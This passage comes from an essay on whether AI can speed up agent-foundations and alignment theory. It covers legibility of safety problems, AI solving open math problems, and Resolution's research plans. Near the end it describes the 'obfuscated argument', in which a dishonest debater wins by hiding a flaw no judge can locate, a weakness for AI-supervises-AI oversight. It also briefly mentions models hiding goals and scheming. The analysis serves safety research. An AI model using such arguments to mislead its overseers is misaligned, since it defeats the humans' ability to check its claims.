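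The history of the field gives him some support. Another participant recalls that around 2012 to 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. The institute later mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time. It may have chosen the wrong pieces, or it may have had too few people or too little time.

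One reply is that mathematicians do more than solve exercises. A participant in the discussion, defending the profession on other grounds, says that part of their job is to invent languages for things nobody could previously describe. If so, a theorist could give them a vague problem and let them find the question. In his survey, Levine suggests that newcomers start with an exercise instead, by choosing a problem in a familiar language and reducing it to the simplest interesting case. Some may then become interested in the larger question.

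Logical induction also shows that a long and unclear inquiry can end in a crisp criterion that other people can use. So Benson-Tilsen's objection is a good reason not to expect a question bank to replace such inquiry, but the bank can still hold what the inquiry produces. The objection may apply even more to AI agents than to people if developers train the agents mainly on tasks with a definite end.

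### Problems that are easy to explain

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (late 2025), Wei Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably not deploy an AI while it remained unsolved. They may deploy despite an illegible problem because they do not see what is wrong. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even do harm, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

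Legibility and crispness are different properties. Any minister can see why an AI should not help a terrorist, but experts may disagree about which answers count as help. MAIS-01 is crisp, but few company leaders would understand it. Still, problems that somebody can explain are easier to collect. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says that it tries to cover illegible work but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

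*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's own list, includes the difficulty of winning a race to build powerful AI while taking enough care over safety, and the likelihood that AI will favour attack over defence. A theorist could model either problem, but the model would have to simplify the strategy and politics that account for much of the difficulty.

One of several readers who replied to Dai doubts that leaders would delay deployment even for a problem they understood. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders do not wait for legible problems to be solved, solving them does not speed up deployment, and Dai's case for avoiding work on them is much weaker. The same reader suspects that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason.

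Another reader points out that legibility is a matter of degree, so working on a problem that people partly understand may help them understand the rest. Dai mentions an argument, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that legible problems are sometimes a necessary step towards less legible ones. For instance, researchers may need to align current models before they can learn to align much more capable ones. Dai answers that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

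The replies weaken the claim that legible work does harm, but the worry about neglect remains, and automation could make the neglect worse. If AI agents quickly solve the problems people can state precisely, a company could point to hundreds of solved problems while those nobody has stated precisely get no attention.

Theorists can help by turning an illegible problem into a crisp question that others understand. But the crisp question may cover only part of the original problem, and leaders may mistake an answer to it for a solution to the whole problem. Dai finds it hard to believe that people can make every problem on his list legible to those who need to understand it. He hopes that future AI advisers might understand these problems instead, but they would need to be good at philosophy, where AI systems' work is hard to check.

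A question bank could at least include unfinished problems and record which part of each is missing. AISI's agenda already contains some problems like this, such as defining a measurable sign that a model is hiding a goal different from the one it was trained to pursue. An agent could suggest definitions, and people would know that they still had to choose among them.

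## Whether AI is speeding up agent foundations

A question bank speeds up a field only if somebody can answer the questions in it. AI systems now prove hard theorems, and some of the work in agent foundations consists of proving theorems, so at least that part should go faster. Some researchers also hope that AI will help them find the definitions they still lack. This can happen only if good definitions exist and are simple enough for a search to find.

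### How well AI does on open problems

There is now strong evidence that AI can prove hard theorems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. AI systems solved some of the problems by themselves, and people who relied heavily on AI solved others.

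AI does not appear to find mostly counterexamples, even though a computer can try a great many candidates. A system that did could tell theorists which conjectures to drop, but it would be much less help in building a theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share, 78 out of 372, for the results that OpenAI released in October. The two counts probably overlap, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

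Trying a problem is also cheap. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI got the 372 results by giving its model about 4,000 problems, and it claims 63% of the results are full solutions. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, a theorist could try 100 conjectures on such a model for $10,000 to $100,000. At OpenAI's success rate, about nine would yield a result, including about six full solutions.

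That rate may not hold in agent foundations. The problems at the top of djbinder's ranking have large literatures, with lemmas and techniques that an AI can combine, while the literature on agent foundations is much smaller. But few people have tried its problems, and some may be easy, as many of the neglected Erdős problems were.

### How much of the work is proving theorems

Faster proofs help only as much as proofs were slowing people down. If AI speeds up a fraction p of somebody's work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

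1 / (1 − p + p/s)

When s is very large, this is close to 1 / (1 − p). For example, someone who spent a third of their time on proofs, and now gets them instantly, becomes 1.5 times as productive. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but that the overall productivity gain is only around 50% because AI is still bad at some of the other steps.

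Nobody has measured p for agent foundations, and it could be small. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove". The proof takes a few pages once the preliminaries are right. Logical induction seems to have been similar, because much of the progress came from finding the right criterion. If theorists spend a tenth of their time on proofs, instant proofs would make them only about 11% faster.

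This calculation assumes that they keep working the same way, which they probably won't. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, described a different way in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A theorist proposes a definition, and AI systems list the conjectures it suggests, prove them or find counterexamples, and run numerical experiments. The theorist can then spend the day trying out definitions.

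This seems the best reason to expect a gain larger than the formula allows. Theorists judged both the logical induction criterion and the early versions of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture largely by working out what followed from them. If AI can work out the consequences of a definition overnight, theorists can discard bad definitions much sooner. They still have to think of the next definition and decide which consequences they want.

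### The assumption that good definitions are simple

The more ambitious hope is that AI could also find the definition. This hope depends on the assumption that many alignment problems, such as corrigibility or getting an AI to learn human values, have solutions that are simple in the way that logical induction, causal models and expected utility maximisation are. One alignment writer calls this the "Simple Alignment Solution Assumption".

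A solution of this kind is a mathematical structure that theorems show to be the only reasonable answer, or nearly so, as they do for probability theory. It is short when stated in the right terms, even if it is awkward to program. Logical induction, for example, is awkward to write in Python but easy to state if one can refer to all polynomial-time Turing machines at once. Experts can recognise such a solution within a few days, although finding it is much harder.

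The writer also suggests searching by training an AI on mathematics alone. The AI would set itself problems and be rewarded for inventing simple structures about which there are many short and useful theorems. A theorem counts as useful if it often helps to prove or disprove randomly generated statements. This measure makes sense only for statements the AI has proved, because anything follows from a contradiction, and "1 = 2" would otherwise count as extremely useful. People would add the properties they wanted, examine the results, and adjust the list of properties. The writer thinks an AI trained this way would be unlikely to manipulate the people reading its output, even if it were very clever.

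Logical induction is good evidence that such solutions sometimes exist. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving was also hopeful because hardly anyone has looked for them. He said the alignment field is at most 25 years old, with very little work done early on, and that some of its topics are only a year or two old. The definitions it needs may therefore be fairly shallow. If they are, he thinks progress could come within six months or a year, whereas deep theory-building could take decades.

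But the writer's three examples are all successes. A fair test would also count the notions that people tried and failed to define this way. Corrigibility may be one, since the requirements in the shutdown problem conflict. The claim about quick recognition is also doubtful. Armstrong's utility indifference was simple and mathematical, but the paper showing that it fails for agents that build other machines came out five years later. Few people were working on the problem, so experts who set out to test the idea might have needed much less time. AI could shorten such a test further.

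The assumption would be hard to refute in general because it is about "many" problems. For a particular notion, a theorem could show that the properties people want are incompatible, and that no weaker set of properties preserves what they cared about. Theorists could also find several non-equivalent definitions, each with good theorems, and have no reason to prefer one. That would count against a unique solution, though one of the definitions might still be useful.

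A failed search would also count against the assumption, but only weakly unless the search had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that corrigibility has a simple definition. If a search would find an existing definition 80% of the time, its failure should lower their estimate to about 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, its failure should lower the estimate only to about 44%. Since nobody has shown that AI is good at proposing definitions, its failures so far are weak evidence that no simple ones exist.

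### What researchers in the field report

In 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable, Wentworth reported that when he and his colleague David Lorell are working, Lorell tries to hand part of their theoretical work to a language model at least once a day on average. The models were most useful as a better search engine, finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally a model combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything novel, the models were almost always useless, producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

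Wentworth said, however, that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had made their coding dramatically faster in the previous few months. It could quickly write a simple experiment that mostly tested what they had asked for. He still thought its taste was mediocre and would not have let it run their research code unsupervised.

Another participant asked whether Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had changed any of this. The pair were still testing both models but already considered them clearly better at the things earlier models did fairly well. The participant had noticed no significant difference, but admitted they had become lazy about checking.

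These reports come from one small team whose questions are mostly still imprecise, and AI probably helps least with questions of that kind. The reports are also out of date, because they predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude. Even so, if the argument about proofs is right, we should expect a model to be excellent at theorems and poor at unfinished ideas.

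The mathematical help that AI gave alignment theorists in 2026 fits the same pattern. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's version of Löb's theorem, a result in agent foundations, and AI also found a counterexample to ARC's conjecture about mechanistic estimates. People had written both statements and knew why they mattered. AI supplied the missing mathematics, and neither case involved a new definition.

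### Resolution's bet on automated theory

The largest deliberate attempt to do this is Resolution, the nonprofit that had agents formalise the resolution of singularities. It launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders include Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work at Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. This theory uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. The rest of the founding team are Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

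The founders argue that, before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, companies' experiments will not provide enough confidence that things will go well. They want principled reasons to expect good behaviour in training to carry over to situations nobody can control. They also see two signs that AI can now do part of this research. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, which makes automated experiments feasible, and AI systems have begun to settle open problems in mathematics.

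The founders also think theory makes automation safer to rely on, because it gives people another way to reject false progress. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a "pseudo-proof" is worth hundreds. Taken literally, this is too strong, because experiments on a real model may reveal something the theorist's assumptions left out. Resolution accepts much of this elsewhere in the announcement. Its proofs will be about simplified models, so it expects experiments to add confidence even to a formal proof. An agent's idea would have to pass both proof and experiment, and either may catch a mistake the other misses.

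Research also takes judgement about which theorems to prove, and the founders suggest in the announcement that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They say AI systems do not yet match the best human researchers in this judgement. They therefore plan to start with people and AI systems building up results together, much as programmers work with coding agents, rather than having a system work alone through a long list of problems. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming, and they cite the paper by Bowkis and colleagues for some of the reasons.

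Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted Resolution $160 million. $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Resolution says the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The money will pay for researchers, AI models to reason with, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder at first. Resolution hopes to raise more from other sources once it has shown that partly automated research works, which it has not yet done.

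### The agent foundations team

Resolution has also hired researchers who are less sure about automation. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the team's members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They will continue the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced logical induction and the early work on corrigibility. Their current projects include a theory of concepts, an account of trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory.

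The team joined Resolution partly to speed up their research with AI, though Gillen does not know how much it will help. He worried that an organisation focused on automating research might make AI systems more capable, which could leave less time. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of existing capabilities, and will avoid automation research that could improve AI in general. He adds that joining does not mean the team endorses everything else the organisation does.

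His larger reservation is that the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon. He generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. The team's research is therefore mainly a bet on there being more time. AI assistance may improve the odds of that bet, but it does not remove the need for more time.

### What Irving thinks theory can deliver

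Irving does not expect theory to prove that a superintelligent AI is safe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said people will not be able to write down such a system's goals precisely before it is too late. He thinks they will fail if safety requires hitting a very precise target, but he hopes the target is wide, so that a model that starts close enough to good behaviour will help correct its successors and move closer to that behaviour.

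Irving thinks theory can describe a system that nobody can test yet. Companies learn about future systems by training the strongest models they can, and researchers can design small experiments that reproduce an expected difficulty. A theorist can write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and work out whether a training method would succeed on it. Irving compares this with physics, where people can calculate how a steel beam behaves without tracking its atoms. A theory of alignment may likewise not need the details of today's neural networks.

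In debates between AI systems, for example, Irving says current models lose accuracy after a few rounds, so experiments with them reveal little about long debates between much stronger systems. A theorist can instead assume debaters of any ability and study who would win.

The wrong side can win with an "obfuscated argument". Beth Barnes found this problem at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater would present a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. Irving says it is easy to write down a theoretical model of this problem, but nobody has a good solution. He expects it could affect any method in which AI systems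 help supervise other AI systems.

People found this obstacle by experiment before anyone had a theory of it. That supports Irving's plan to combine theory and experiment, and weakens any claim that theorists would have predicted the obstacle on their own. Theorists can now show which versions of debate avoid the problem, and under what assumptions. An organisation like Resolution could then tell a company that one method fails in a simple model and another succeeds, and suggest testing the second on the company's own systems.

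The strongest results Resolution hopes to prove are asymptotic guarantees that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data. Theorists have such guarantees for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to prove them for neural networks either. It would make assumptions about the training process and then try to bring actual practice as close to them as possible. The result would be reassuring only to the extent that somebody could show that practice matched the assumptions.

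Irving also values negative results. If a mathematical model shows that alignment is hard in some respect, companies have a reason to slow down, and theorists know what a better method must overcome. He points out that complexity theorists celebrate three well-known obstacles to proving that P ≠ NP. AI may be particularly suited to finding such obstacles, since a single valid counterexample can be enough.

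### What could still hold the field back

Much of the work has to happen in sequence. For example, a theory of trust between agents may need an account of what an agent's concepts are, and nobody can use that account until it is finished. Extra AI systems can explore more versions of each step, but they cannot start on a step that nobody has formulated. Resolution cites a similar limit as one reason for putting several research areas in one organisation. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligent AI arrives in three years, they get only six rounds.

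People must also understand the results. *Even more on AI and math*, written by a researcher whose own open problem AI has solved, expresses doubt that there are enough people to understand a flood of AI proofs in depth. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects OpenAI's 372 results to lead to all sorts of new work if and when the relevant mathematicians understand the ideas in them, but he allows that AI models could take over this task too. The task would be harder to leave to AI in agent foundations, because Gillen's team wants a theory for understanding minds, including those of AI systems, and a theory that only AI systems understood would defeat much of the purpose.

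Few people can do this kind of judging. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how quickly funders can spend money on alignment, and that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage for others. It does not currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring, although Gillen's team hopes to hire interns and junior researchers later. Training new judges may also become harder if AI does more of the proofs that beginners used to learn on. But AI can explain things to beginners as many times as they need, so it could make training easier or harder overall.

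The most serious obstacle is that AI also speeds up capabilities research. Irving thinks AI helps capabilities research more than alignment research, because developers can usually recover from a capabilities failure but may not recover from an alignment failure.

Theorists could therefore work faster and still have finished less by the time companies build the system that the theory is supposed to make safe. Suppose that, without AI help, the theorists need 12 years to complete their programme and companies need 6 years to build the system. The theorists would be halfway through when it arrived. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast but doubles the pace of capabilities research, the system arrives after 3 years, and they have done the equivalent of 4.5 years of work rather than 6. AI helps them finish more before the system arrives only if it speeds up their work more than it speeds up capabilities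 research.

Some theory could even speed up the companies. A better understanding of how neural networks learn may help people train stronger ones. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, but to review its work for such uses first. The writer who proposed searching for simple mathematical structures saw the same danger. The search could find AIXI-tl, an idealised general-purpose agent with limits on its running time and program length. AIXI-tl is far too slow to use, but a search that can find it might also find an efficient design. The writer would show the output only to people who would not rush to run it.

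A slowdown in capabilities research would change the comparison, because theorists would keep the help they already get from AI and have more time to use it. Irving favours a slowdown and thinks it should already have begun. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that people have learned only a little of what current models can do, and would keep finding new uses for them even if companies trained no new models for ten years.
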